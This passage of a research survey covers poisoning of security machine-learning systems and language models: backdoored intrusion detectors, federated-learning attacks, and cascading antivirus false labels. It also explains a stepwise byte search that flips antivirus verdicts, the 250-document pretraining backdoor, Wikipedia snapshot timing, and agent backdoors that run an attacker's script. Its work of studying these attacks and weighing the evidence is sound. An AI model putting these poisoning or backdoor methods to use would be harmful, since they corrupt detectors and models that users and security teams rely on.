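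| Poison fraction of the training data | Attack success before pruning | Attack success after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 28% | 3% |
| 0.002% | 79% | 1% |
| 0.005% | 100% | 26% |
| 0.010% | 100% | 1% |
| 0.050% | 100% | 1% |

Timing features made the best triggers. Several came close to full success with very little poison, averaged over the four kinds of attack, while packets per second required much more. When Spelter and colleagues poisoned two packet-rate features together, the average success rate was close to 100% even at the lowest fractions tested. A trigger in both flow duration and the total gap between outgoing packets reached 100% success for two kinds of attack at a poisoning fraction of 0.005%, and accuracy on clean data stayed at about 97%.

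To find the feature that carries the trigger, their method changes one feature at a time and measures how large a change makes the model classify attack traffic as benign. Clean models are also very sensitive to some features, so this measurement alone can miss the trigger. In one test, the poisoned feature ranked only 21st. The method therefore trains a second model on a small set of trusted data to imitate the first model's normal behaviour, runs the same tests on both, and ranks the features by how much the results differ.

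The comparison ranked the poisoned feature first in two of the three cases Spelter and colleagues describe and second in the other. But the ranking cannot show whether a model has a backdoor. The method divides each difference by the largest one it finds, so if the two models differ at all, some feature will score at least 0.67 out of a possible 1.14. In one poisoned model, an unpoisoned feature ranked second with exactly that score. Spelter and colleagues give no scores for a model without a backdoor, which would show how often the method raises a false alarm.

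Once the defender has identified the trigger, pruning can weaken the backdoor without access to the original training data. The defender compares how the network's neurons respond to inputs with and without the trigger, then switches off those whose responses differ most until the attack success rate falls below a chosen level. A short round of training on clean data restores accuracy. As the table shows, this procedure almost eliminated the backdoor except at a poisoning rate of 0.005%, the lowest at which the attack had fully succeeded. Spelter and colleagues note this exception but do not explain it. They tested one data set and one type of model.

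### Detectors that many sites train together

Federated learning lets many sites train one detector without sharing their traffic. Each site trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the updated copy to a central server. The server averages the copies and sends the result back for another round. This protects privacy but prevents the server from checking the training records for poison.

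Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System*, attacked DÏoT, a federated intrusion detector for household devices such as cameras and smart plugs. The router in each home learns the normal traffic of each type of device and flags anything else. In earlier attacks on federated learning, the attacker often controlled some of the participants, which here would be the routers. Nguyen and colleagues assumed that the attacker controlled only some household devices, which are usually much easier to break into.

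A compromised device mixes small amounts of malicious traffic with its normal traffic. If the router does not detect the malicious traffic, it trains on both, and the shared model gradually learns to accept that traffic in every home. Nguyen and colleagues call this a backdoor, although the attacker adds no separate trigger. The method therefore resembles the gradual attacks on network anomaly detectors.

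They tested the attack on recorded traffic from 46 devices and from Mirai, malware that takes over such devices. On average, a device could add malicious traffic equal to about 37% of its normal traffic before the system raised an alarm. In a test with 100 routers and one type of weather station, an attacker with devices in 20 homes added 35%. The shared model then accepted all the malicious traffic and still recognised all the normal traffic. If every home contributed the same amount of data, the malicious traffic made up about 6.5% of all the training traffic. The attack did not fully succeed when 5% or fewer of the homes had a compromised device.

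Two defences at the server also failed. The first sorted the submitted models into two groups and discarded the smaller one. With compromised devices in 25 of the 100 homes, it detected the poisoned models when the attacker added 30% malicious traffic but missed them at 20%, where the attack succeeded completely after three rounds. The second limited the size of each update and added random noise to the average. The attack still succeeded after four rounds, and the share of normal traffic that the model recognised fell to 94.2% at the highest noise level.

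An attacker who corrupts one site's data without planting a backdoor may achieve much less. In *BRFID* (2026), one of three sites trained on data with flipped labels, but the joint detector's accuracy stayed stable. The other sites had correctly labeled examples of the same traffic. With a backdoor, the other sites are unlikely to have traffic that contains the trigger, so their models do little to correct it.

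Tusar and Sazid (2026), in *When Does Trust Help?*, tested defences in which the server trains a reference model on a small set of trusted data and gives less weight to sites whose models differ from that model. In the basic set-up, two of ten sites were malicious. They added a trigger to some of their records, labelled those records benign, and also sent the server harmful updates. This attacker is stronger than Nguyen and colleagues' because it controls whole sites.

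The trigger added a fixed number of standard deviations to several features. With a small trigger of 0.5, the attack success rate was 40% without a defence, 23% with an established defence called FLTrust and 10% with RepGuard, which Tusar and Sazid designed. With a trigger of 2 or more, it was close to 100% in all three cases. A very strong trigger of 5 defeated the defences on two of three data sets, but on the third they reduced the success rate from almost 100% to between 40% and 59%.

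Tusar and Sazid argue that researchers reported better results for some earlier defences because they had given those defences the trigger, which a real defender would rarely know. When Tusar and Sazid gave RepGuard the trigger, the attack's success rate in a test with a trigger of 1 fell from 49% to 12%. They ran each test six times, and the results often varied widely. One version of RepGuard had a large advantage after three runs, but the advantage disappeared after six.

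Tusar and Sazid also class the trimmed mean among the methods that do not stop strong backdoors. This simpler way of combining the models discards the highest and lowest values that the sites submit for each parameter and averages the rest. But in *PVBRF-ID* (2026), a study of intrusion detection for oilfield networks, the trimmed mean reduced the backdoor's success rate to 5%, while plain averaging and the study's own filter both left it at 100%. The filter missed the backdoor updates because they were small and similar to honest ones. Multi-Krum, which keeps the models that are closest to one another, stopped the backdoor almost completely in five of ten runs and not at all in the other five.

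## Corrupted labels: antivirus verdicts and user spam reports

A backdoor attack can use correctly labelled poisoned samples, because the trigger misleads the model. Other attackers corrupt the source of the labels, such as the antivirus engines that classify uploaded files or the users who report spam.

### Why security labels are borrowed

Large malware data sets contain too many files for analysts to label by hand, so their builders often rely on the verdicts of the roughly 70 antivirus engines on VirusTotal. Anyone can upload a file there, and subscribers can download the files and reports. According to *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, a common rule is to label a file malicious if about ten or more engines flag it, and benign if none or only a few do. The labels in EMBER, the data set used in many of the backdoor experiments, come from VirusTotal results.

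Counting antivirus verdicts protects against one engine's mistake only if the engines make mistakes independently. Antivirus companies license each other's engines and exchange samples, so one company's mistake can spread to others.

Mail filters get their labels from users. *The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes how Google's filters learned from clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". Many users rarely or never clicked either button, and many hardly ever checked the spam folder for legitimate mail, so the engineers had few labels for a very large amount of mail.

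This scarcity gives each false report more weight. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 recipients of a spam campaign report it as spam. If the spammer also sends the message to 300 accounts they control and clicks "Not Spam" in each, 75% of the labels are false, although the spammer controls only about 3% of the accounts. In the SpamBayes experiments of Nelson and colleagues, by contrast, the attack emails were correctly labeled as spam.

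### One false verdict, many copies

Antivirus companies knew by 2010 that false verdicts could spread. Kalkuhl (2010), an analyst at the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab, described an experiment in which a German computer magazine created a harmless file, asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged the file. Under the ten-engine rule, a data set builder would have labelled it malicious because of a single deliberate error.

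Kaspersky then ran its own version of the experiment. According to a 2015 Reuters report, which iTnews republished as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, the company created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that they were malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies had declared them dangerous. Kaspersky Lab (2015) says that there were 20 files, and that the company published the experiment and gave the samples to the media.

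Dr.Web, another Russian company, did a similar test without marking any file as malicious. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company had sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and told the laboratory they were harmless. Seven products flagged them at once, and a week later half of the products did. The first seven errors may have been ordinary false positives, but the later increase suggests copying.

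Kalkuhl and David Harley of the rival company ESET discussed the problem in Securelist's *Cascading false positives*. They pointed out that VirusTotal's operator had never endorsed using the service to validate samples, and they expected the practice to give misleading results. None of these experiments measured a trained model, but they show that verdicts from many engines can provide much less evidence than the same number of independent verdicts.

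### Microsoft's printer detections

Somebody exploited this copying in an attack on Microsoft. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013), written by two Microsoft employees, reports that on 7 March 2013 the company's antivirus software began to flag three legitimate programs as malware: a Brother printer installer, an Epson service and a file utility. The error affected hundreds of thousands of customers, and Microsoft took up to eight hours to correct it.

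The slides for their talk, Batchelder and Jia (2013), *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, make it possible to follow the attack:

1. The attacker took clean files and inserted fragments of antivirus signatures into the section that normally holds icons and text.
2. The attacker uploaded about 300 of these files to VirusTotal through Tor, a network that hides a user's location.
3. Many antivirus companies flagged the files and passed them on to others.
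4. Microsoft's automated system treated such a file as disguised malware and generated a signature intended to catch variants as well. It based the signature on the clean part of the file.
5. The signature therefore also matched the genuine program on customers' computers.

A partner company copied one of the signatures and had the same false positive. The outcome resembles that of the 2006 allergy attacks, in which Chung and Mok made a worm signature generator block ordinary web requests.

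A second wave of about 2,000 junk files began in late April. One of Microsoft's signature types identified files partly by a short checksum, which different files can share. If an attacker built a junk file with the same checksum as a legitimate program and got Microsoft to flag it, the signature would also match the program. This wave nearly caused another false positive. Microsoft then required such signatures to also match a longer, more reliable fingerprint.

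Two of the crafted files also appeared in the August test set of AV-Test, an organisation that rates antivirus products. A company that correctly ignored these files could have lost marks for missing malware, which gave it a reason to adopt the false label.

This is the best-documented case outside the laboratory, because Microsoft traced its own mistake to the crafted files. It proves that planted files caused an automated system to make wrong decisions on a large scale, but not that they changed a machine learning model. Batchelder and Jia describe a system that combined file analysis, reputation and other companies' verdicts, and they do not identify a trained statistical model in it.

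### The allegation against Kaspersky

Reuters reported in August 2015 that Kaspersky had carried out attacks of this kind, citing two anonymous former employees who said they were among a small group that knew about the operation. They said that for more than ten years, and mostly between 2009 and 2013, the company had tricked rivals into flagging harmless files. The alleged targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast. The alleged motives were to punish smaller companies that copied Kaspersky's detections and to gain market share.

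The technique they described closely resembles the one used against Microsoft. Engineers would add malicious code to a common program and upload the result anonymously to VirusTotal. Rival engines would flag the altered file and, if it looked enough like the original, start flagging the original as well.

Kaspersky Lab denied ever running a secret campaign and called the accusations "meritless and simply false". It said it had been a victim itself in 2012, when an unknown party uploaded bad files to VirusTotal. According to iTnews, the company then misclassified files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam.

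Other companies did receive such files. AVG's former chief technology officer said they arrived in waves about four times a year for roughly four years, ending in early 2013. Avast found doctored network drivers in many language versions. Its chief operating officer suspected malware writers who "wanted to have some fun", but he said this before the allegation became public and did not comment on the allegation afterwards.

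There is therefore strong evidence that somebody was planting files, but only weak evidence that it was Kaspersky. The former employees would not describe any specific attack in detail, and Reuters had no evidence connecting Kaspersky to the printer case. Sharov, a competitor, told KrebsOnSecurity he was not sure that Kaspersky had deliberately attacked anyone, and he questioned the timing of the story. In 2013 Batchelder had told his staff not to look for the culprit, because he cared more about fixing the industry's reliance on trust. As in the Microsoft case, the reports describe wrong detections, and nobody showed that a trained model had changed.

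### Mutated ransomware on VirusTotal

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a case called "VirusTotal Poisoning". PromptRiskDB dates it to 2020, and AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, reproduces the description. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. Somebody had uploaded many samples in a short time. All had the same compile time and equivalent text strings, and their code was 74% to 98% similar.

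The researchers found that someone had used metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code, to turn one file into many variants. Some variants could not run, but antivirus engines still classified them as part of the ransomware family.

An early version of the ATLAS entry, *added VirusTotal case-study*, also states that most of the variants would not run and that they "poisoned the dataset" that machine learning models use to identify the family. It credits the report to Christiaan Beek and McAfee's research team. The similarities between the files are good evidence of a deliberate flood, but the entry gives no measurement of any model before and after the flood, and the descriptions do not establish the uploader's purpose.

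The likely effect on a detector is also unclear. A non-working variant of ransomware is harmless, so labelling it "ransomware" is arguably wrong. But if it still looks like ransomware, training on it might do little damage, or even help the detector recognise rewritten copies. The uploads could harm the detector if the rewriting tool left unusual features that also occur in legitimate software, or if the many near-copies crowded out other examples of the family.

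### False reports to Gmail

Bursztein (2018), of Google, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting large amounts of spam as "not spam". Google counted at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

The target here was definitely a trained classifier, and the attackers attempted an integrity attack. Bursztein worked at Google and could draw on its data, which makes his account credible. But he did not publish the number of false reports, explain how Google recognised them or say whether the filter's decisions changed. His account establishes that spammers tried to poison the filter, but not that they succeeded.

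Gmail combined a reputation system, a large linear classifier, a neural network and other methods, so an attacker who shifted only one of them might see little change in the mail that Gmail delivered. But Taylor and colleagues had described Google using the same user clicks both to rate senders and to learn filtering rules, so a false report could affect several components.

Bursztein described a second abuse of user reports, which he called "feedback weaponization", in which an attacker reports legitimate content as abusive, for instance to hurt a competitor. In 2017 users of the message board 4chan gave CNN's mobile app thousands of one-star ratings to lower its rank in the app stores. Ratings can lower an app's rank without any model learning from them, so the users manipulated a feedback system but did not necessarily poison training data.

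### Getting antivirus engines to write the wrong label

Two studies from 2026 measured how wrong labels affect a trained detector, which these real cases leave unanswered. The attack in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* exploits a difference between antivirus engines and learned detectors. Many engines look for particular byte patterns, so changing a few bytes can reverse their verdict. A learned detector usually combines evidence from the whole file, such as how often each byte value occurs, so the same change barely affects it. The attacker can therefore cause a file to get the opposite label while barely changing the features the detector learns from.

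To get malware labelled benign, the attacker searches for the bytes on which an engine's verdict depends:

1. The attacker overwrites the second half of the malware file with a neutral byte value and scans it again.
2. If the engine no longer flags the file, an important byte lies in that half. Otherwise the attacker continues with the first half.
3. The attacker keeps halving the range until a single byte remains. A file of one megabyte takes about 20 scans.
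4. The attacker overwrites this byte permanently and repeats the search until the engine accepts the file.

Overwriting at most 20 bytes per engine reversed the verdicts of 13 antivirus engines in 91% of attempts on average. The poisoned files do not have to run, because the detector only trains on them.

To get harmless software labelled malicious, the attacker cuts out the bytes around one of these important positions and inserts them into ten benign files. If an engine flags at least half of the ten, the attacker keeps the sequence for use in other files. The researchers found such sequences for ten of the 13 engines, where the insertions reversed the verdict in 86% of attempts on average. Counting the other three engines as failures lowers the average to 66%.

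In 2026 Lan, Demetrio and colleagues had already used a method called AndroVenom to get harmless Android apps labelled malicious. It hid planted patterns in a part of the app that common detectors do not read, so the attacker had to know about this gap. The newer attack does not require this knowledge, and it can also get malicious apps labelled harmless.

### Sixty targets and eight detectors

The researchers chose 30 malware files and 30 benign ones as targets. For each target they made a wrongly labelled version and up to 100 slight variants, for example with a different timestamp or an extra section. They trained eight detectors on the poisoned data. The detectors used different features, including raw bytes, program instructions, graphs of program structure and images generated from the file. The attack counted as successful if a detector misjudged the unmodified target.

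| Poison files per target | Malware accepted, Microsoft Defender labels | Harmless software blocked, Microsoft Defender labels | Malware accepted, labels from 13 engines | Harmless software blocked, labels from 13 engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 75% | 54% | 58% |
| 25 | 93% | 89% | 84% | 80% |
| 100 | 98% | 97% | 97% | 88% |

When labels came from 13 engines and the attack used 100 poison files per target, every detector misjudged at least 87% of the 60 targets. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by no more than 0.15 percentage points on clean files in any setting.

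The experiment poisoned all 60 targets at once, so at 100 files per target the poison made up 3.7% of the training set. The researchers also tested two targets separately, the WannaCry ransomware and the main program of Kaspersky's antivirus software. With 100 poison files for either target, all eight detectors misjudged it. With five files per target and labels from 13 engines, four detectors accepted WannaCry and six blocked the Kaspersky program.

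The success rates assume that the attacker has already reversed the labels and that the victim collects all the poison files. The targets came from the test set, so the training data contained up to 100 mislabelled near-copies of a target and presumably no correctly labelled copy of it. Malware already in circulation would probably have correctly labelled copies in the feed, which would counteract the poison.

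A file was labeled malicious if any of the 13 engines flagged it, so malware had to fool all 13, while harmless software needed to trigger only one. The researchers still inserted byte sequences for as many engines as they could. They suggest that the extra bytes made the poison less similar to the target, which would explain why blocking succeeded less often than the attack in the other direction. An attacker who inserted fewer sequences might do better.

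In a test on VirusTotal, the insertions made benign files look malicious but did not make malware look benign. The average number of engines that flagged the 30 benign files rose from 0 to 25.9, well above the usual threshold of ten. The average for the 30 malware files fell from 52.4 to 29.4, which is still enough for a "malicious" label. Poisoning a detector to block harmless software is therefore feasible with real VirusTotal labels if someone collects the files for training. Poisoning it to accept malware has worked only with the researchers' own panel of engines. The researchers estimate that fooling about 70 engines would require changing only 0.063% of a file, but they did not test this.

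### What the baseline of 26.1% measures

*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) studies a simpler source of wrong labels. Malware authors already modify their files to evade detectors. If the label source also misses a modified file, the file enters the next training set as "benign" and can poison another detector trained on that set.

They used five automatic tools to modify tens of thousands of malware files, for example by adding unused sections or imports or by compressing the program. They then added some of the modified files to the training data of a new classifier. When these files made up 0.5% of the training data and were all labeled "benign", the classifier missed 92.8% of a separate set of modified malware, compared with 26.1% when it was trained without them.

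Both percentages refer only to malware that the tools had already modified to evade detection. On the ordinary test set, the original and poisoned classifiers both had an F1 score of 0.9960. The poisoning made this way of disguising malware much more effective, probably because each tool leaves similar traces in the files it modifies. A classifier that learns to associate those traces with benign software will accept other files from the same tool, much as it would accept files containing a backdoor trigger.

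Košťál and Jureček simulated the labels in this experiment, varying the share of modified files they mislabelled from zero to 100%. When they mislabelled none or 10%, the classifier generally missed fewer modified files than before. At 20% or more it missed more, whatever the poison fraction. The 92.8% result is therefore the worst case, in which every modified file fools the label source. In their VirusTotal tests, most of the ten leading antivirus products resisted the modified files fairly well, although some other engines were easy to fool.

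The starting point of 26.1% also depends on the data. The malware came from only 17 families and included many similar files, and Košťál and Jureček believe that the classifier had overfitted, learning details of these files that do not generalise. It detected only 27.5% of the malware in a second, more varied collection. A classifier trained on that second collection missed 72.9% of the modified files before any poisoning, so poisoning had less room to make it worse. After the experiment, they also found that one tool had sometimes returned unchanged or duplicate files, which they expect had little effect on the results. They did not check whether the modified malware still worked.

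### How often poisoning happens

The companies' own accounts suggest attempts were frequent, at least for some years. Batchelder and Jia reported thousands of crafted files and suspect reports a month in 2013, AVG's account implies about 16 waves over four years, and Google saw four large attempts on Gmail within a few months. Bursztein said skewing training data was the most common type of poisoning Google observed.

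These figures cannot be turned into a rate because they come from a few large companies, cover different periods, and count different units (files, waves and campaigns). They also count attempts, whether or not they succeeded. The only confirmed harm to users in these accounts came from wrong detections, and none of the accounts includes a comparison of a trained model before and after an attack.

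That gap is weak evidence that successful poisoning is rare. Microsoft discovered its problem because a false positive on a popular printer driver produced thousands of complaints. Users don't complain when a poisoned detector accepts one additional malware file, and in the 2026 experiments the detector's overall accuracy barely changed. Even visible errors can be hard to attribute to poisoning, because antivirus products make mistakes for many reasons and companies often correct them after only a few customers notice.

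There are better reasons to think that criminals usually choose evasion. Bursztein described underground services that test a malicious file against all the antivirus products, and others that repackage it until no product detects it, sometimes with a warranty. Their customers can use the file at once. An attacker who poisons the training data has to wait until someone collects the files, trains on them and releases the new detector, and usually cannot tell whether it worked. Spammers face a shorter delay because mail filters learn continuously, and they can check the result by sending themselves a message. This may be why the clearest reports of attempts to poison a trained model come from Gmail.

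Newer reports use the word "poisoning" more broadly. In 2025, the security company Trend Micro contributed a case to ATLAS that it calls a "real-world data poisoning attack" on a cloud-hosted AI model. The case concerns exposed registries (online stores of software) that held 1,453 AI models. An attacker with access to a stored model could alter it directly, which would be model poisoning rather than data poisoning.

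## Language models trained on public text and code

Programmers now use large language models to write code, and security analysts use them to summarise threat reports and explain alerts. A poisoned model could therefore introduce a vulnerability or mislead an analyst, even in an organisation whose malware detector works perfectly.

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The first stage of its training, pretraining, uses text mostly from the web. Developers then fine-tune the model on smaller, more carefully chosen sets of examples so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Anyone can publish a web page, comment on one or edit Wikipedia, so outsiders can write some of the pretraining text. They also control the labels in that text, because the label at each point is the next token they wrote.

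### Expired domains and timed edits

Most poisoning research had assumed that an attacker could get records into the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on ten large public image datasets, most of them with captions. Maintainers usually publish only a list of web addresses and any captions, and each user downloads the images. Some of the domains later expire, and anyone can then buy one and put a different image at the old address. The caption on the list stays the same, so the attacker looks for domains whose captions suit the attack.

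At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, for $60 a year. Carlini and colleagues bought six domains per dataset, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in a private copy of LAION-400M, and the resulting model misclassified a chosen image in 60% of attempts. They searched two of the datasets for signs that somebody had already used this method and found none.

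Their second attack, on Wikipedia, is more relevant to language models, which often train on its periodic snapshots. If an attacker edits an article shortly before the snapshot software copies it, the snapshot keeps the edit even after an editor has removed it from the live page. At the time, a snapshot of the English edition began on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. The software copied articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an article copied five hours into one snapshot would be copied about five hours into the next. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict an article's copying time to within about 30 minutes. Editors reverted most vandalism within minutes, but about 32% of reversions took more than an hour.

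An attacker using this method could have poisoned an estimated 6.5% of English articles, and between 0.95% and 25.3% in other languages. The researchers calculated these figures without editing any articles, and did not account for the bans and rate limits that a mass edit would run into.

The maintainers of six of the datasets responded by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, which lets a downloader detect a replacement. The most popular download tool added an option to check these hashes. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, and Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order or delaying the release of each snapshot so that editors could clean it.

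### The 250-document experiments

Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens of poison. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker might need far less. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained each model size on a standard amount of text, about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice that amount.

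The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poison documents at random through the training text. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. They wanted to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

To test the attack, they gave each model 300 openings of ordinary documents, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of the text the model wrote next. Perplexity is higher for less predictable text, and an increase of 50 already indicates noticeable nonsense. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poison documents, but the attack did not succeed with 100.

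An average poison document contained 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. As a share of all training tokens, this gives:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of 250 poison documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The poisoned share of the training data falls by a factor of about 22 from the smallest model to the largest, but the attack worked about equally well on both. If success depended on the share, matching the smallest model's 0.0035% would have taken about 5,400 poisoned documents in the largest. The required number may still vary with model size, since the experiments only place it between 100 and 250 for every model. It could have doubled from the smallest model to the largest without changing the results.

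A plausible reason is that clean text never contains the trigger, so it does little to correct the poison, as with the backdoors in federated detectors. Similarly, when a word appears only in spam, its smoothed SpamBayes score depends on how many spam messages contain it, regardless of the size of the inbox. The attacker's share of the data matters more in attacks that shift a mean, because genuine records offset the poisoned ones.

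Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours. They resumed training a model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they varied the poison fraction from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poison examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poison examples needed.

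Gibberish output is at most a nuisance, and Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with "low-stakes behaviors". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data. The largest model tested was much smaller than frontier models, and Souly and colleagues did not put their pretrained models through realistic safety training. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

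### Landing 250 documents in a web crawl

Writing 250 documents is easy, but the attacker also has to get them past the software that collects and filters web text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chances for comments on other people's websites. They used pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and simulated the comments instead of posting them:

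1. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments.
2. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments.
3. Of the pages that remained, 5.5% passed the filters for format, language and quality.

Multiplying these figures gives 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to place 250 documents. Only about 6,500 of those pages would have comments, and an attacker who identified them in advance could skip the rest. But many sites block automated comments or require an account, and a page in one crawl may be missing from the next. Advertisements, which Graf and colleagues also considered, do not work because their content never reaches the extracted text.

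Combining this estimate with the 250-document result requires some caution because the planted comments were ordinary questions and answers of about 38 words, while the poison documents were much longer and mostly gibberish. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the gibberish poison but preserved about two thirds of false claims.

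### Count and share in later studies

*SilentCall* (2026) supports the importance of the poison count with 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant a hidden tool-use backdoor in Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. The runs used 25 to 3,181 poison examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. The number of poison examples determined whether the backdoor took hold, while the poison fraction showed no steady relationship with success. Near the minimum count, the outcome depended on the random seed. However, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, which tests dilution much less strongly than the hundredfold range used by Souly and colleagues.

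When there were fewer clean examples than poison examples, the backdoor tended to appear without its trigger, which would reveal it. When there were at least as many clean examples as poison examples, 31 of the 36 models with a working backdoor showed the behaviour on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger.

The results of Graf and colleagues are also better explained by the number of poison tokens than by their share of the training data, at least before fine-tuning. They poisoned pretraining data with text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, and used about 40 training tokens per parameter. A model with 65 million parameters and 0.01% poison therefore trained on about 260,000 poison tokens, and its preference for the favoured company rose by 9.5 percentage points. A model with 709 million parameters trained on about 284,000, and its preference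 rose by 11.1 points, although poison made up only 0.001% of its data. The results were less similar in another pair of models, where about 600,000 poison tokens raised the preference by 16.0 points in a model with 150 million parameters and 520,000 raised it by 11.2 points in one with 1.3 billion.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) complicates the rule. In its experiments, models were trained on requests for numbers, each answered with a list of numbers. The user was called Michael in the poison examples and had another name in the clean ones. The trained models answered some of Michael's ordinary questions in German. Models trained only on poison examples gave at most 4.0% of their answers in German, even with twenty times as many poison examples. Diluting the poison with clean examples could strengthen the effect, perhaps because the model learned from the contrast that the name matters. With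 the training set fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect did not rise steadily with the poison fraction.

The share clearly matters when the damage is general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a poisoned model becomes at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed

Δ ≈ C × ε^a,

where ε is the share of poisoned tokens, and C and *a* vary with the size of the model and how long it has trained. Doubling the share thus multiplies the damage by 2^a, however many tokens that involves. This does not contradict the 250-document result, because Halder and colleagues did not measure backdoors. Ordinary text competes with poison that affects every prediction, but not with poison that matters only after a trigger.

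### Surviving later training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor meant to make an AI agent download and run a script from the attacker's website, and tracked it through later training. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which up to 0.1% was poison. They then used clean data to train each model into an agent that types commands on a user's computer.

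One trigger was a rare string of punctuation that the attacker must place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user at the targeted company might supply unknowingly. The most effective poison described the rule in ordinary prose. One document was a programmer's note saying that a script at such a path now runs the command.

The table shows the share of prompts for which the finished agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts when 0.1% of the training data was poisoned.

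| Parameters | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Three further stages of clean training barely weakened the path backdoor in the largest model, and the attack was not apparent from the model's performance on ordinary tasks. Sample conversations that demonstrated the behaviour were much less effective than prose, reaching only 3.2% with the path trigger in the same model.

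These results used far more than 250 poison documents. At 0.1%, the training text contained roughly 500,000. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the rare string in the largest model, and the command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts for 1.4% of prompts, so the success rate per attempt could be as low as 0.04%. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier study. Harder behaviours seem to need more poison, although the 1.4% comes from a single training run and nobody tried the more effective path trigger at this level.

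Graf and colleagues found the opposite relationship with model size. After fine-tuning on clean data, their smallest model kept about 40% of its shift towards the favoured company, while their two largest kept under 15%. The larger models were trained on up to 20 times as much poison, so a lack of poison does not explain this. The results may differ because the studies planted different behaviours. A preference between two companies can affect many ordinary answers, so fine-tuning can change it, whereas a triggered command almost never appears in clean training data. The two studies also cover mostly different model sizes, so neither establishes how well poison would survive in a frontier model.

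### Assistants that suggest insecure code

A poisoned coding assistant can do harm without running any code, because a programmer may accept a vulnerable suggestion and release it as part of a product. *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) describes how Schuster and colleagues poisoned two code-completion models in 2021 to make them recommend insecure encryption, such as AES in ECB mode. This mode encrypts identical blocks of data identically, so patterns remain visible.

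Tran and colleagues used a programmer's formatting style as the trigger. Many software projects require an automatic formatter, so a developer can supply the trigger with every request without typing anything unusual. In their best result, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote code that failed to check its input properly in 95% of cases when the style matched. Its scores on two standard coding tests fell by less than 5%. However, this attacker fine-tunes the whole model and publishes it for others to download, so the experiment does not show that a model could learn the trigger from planted web pages.

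An attacker needs less control to poison a model through user feedback. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), poisoned feedback favoured code that disables the check of a website's security certificate, which lets an impostor intercept the connection. After training on this feedback, the model chose the insecure version in 53% of multiple-choice tests and wrote it in 60% of open-ended solutions. Its general knowledge score stayed at about 70%. The attack resembles the false "not spam" reports at Gmail, except that the feedback changes what the model writes.

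### Fake threat intelligence

Security teams also rely on threat intelligence, which includes published reports about malware and attackers. In 2021, Ranade and colleagues used the language model GPT-2 to write fake reports and added them to a collection of security texts and a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts). Professional threat hunters often accepted the fakes as genuine. A false report might blame the wrong group for an attack or recommend a useless fix.

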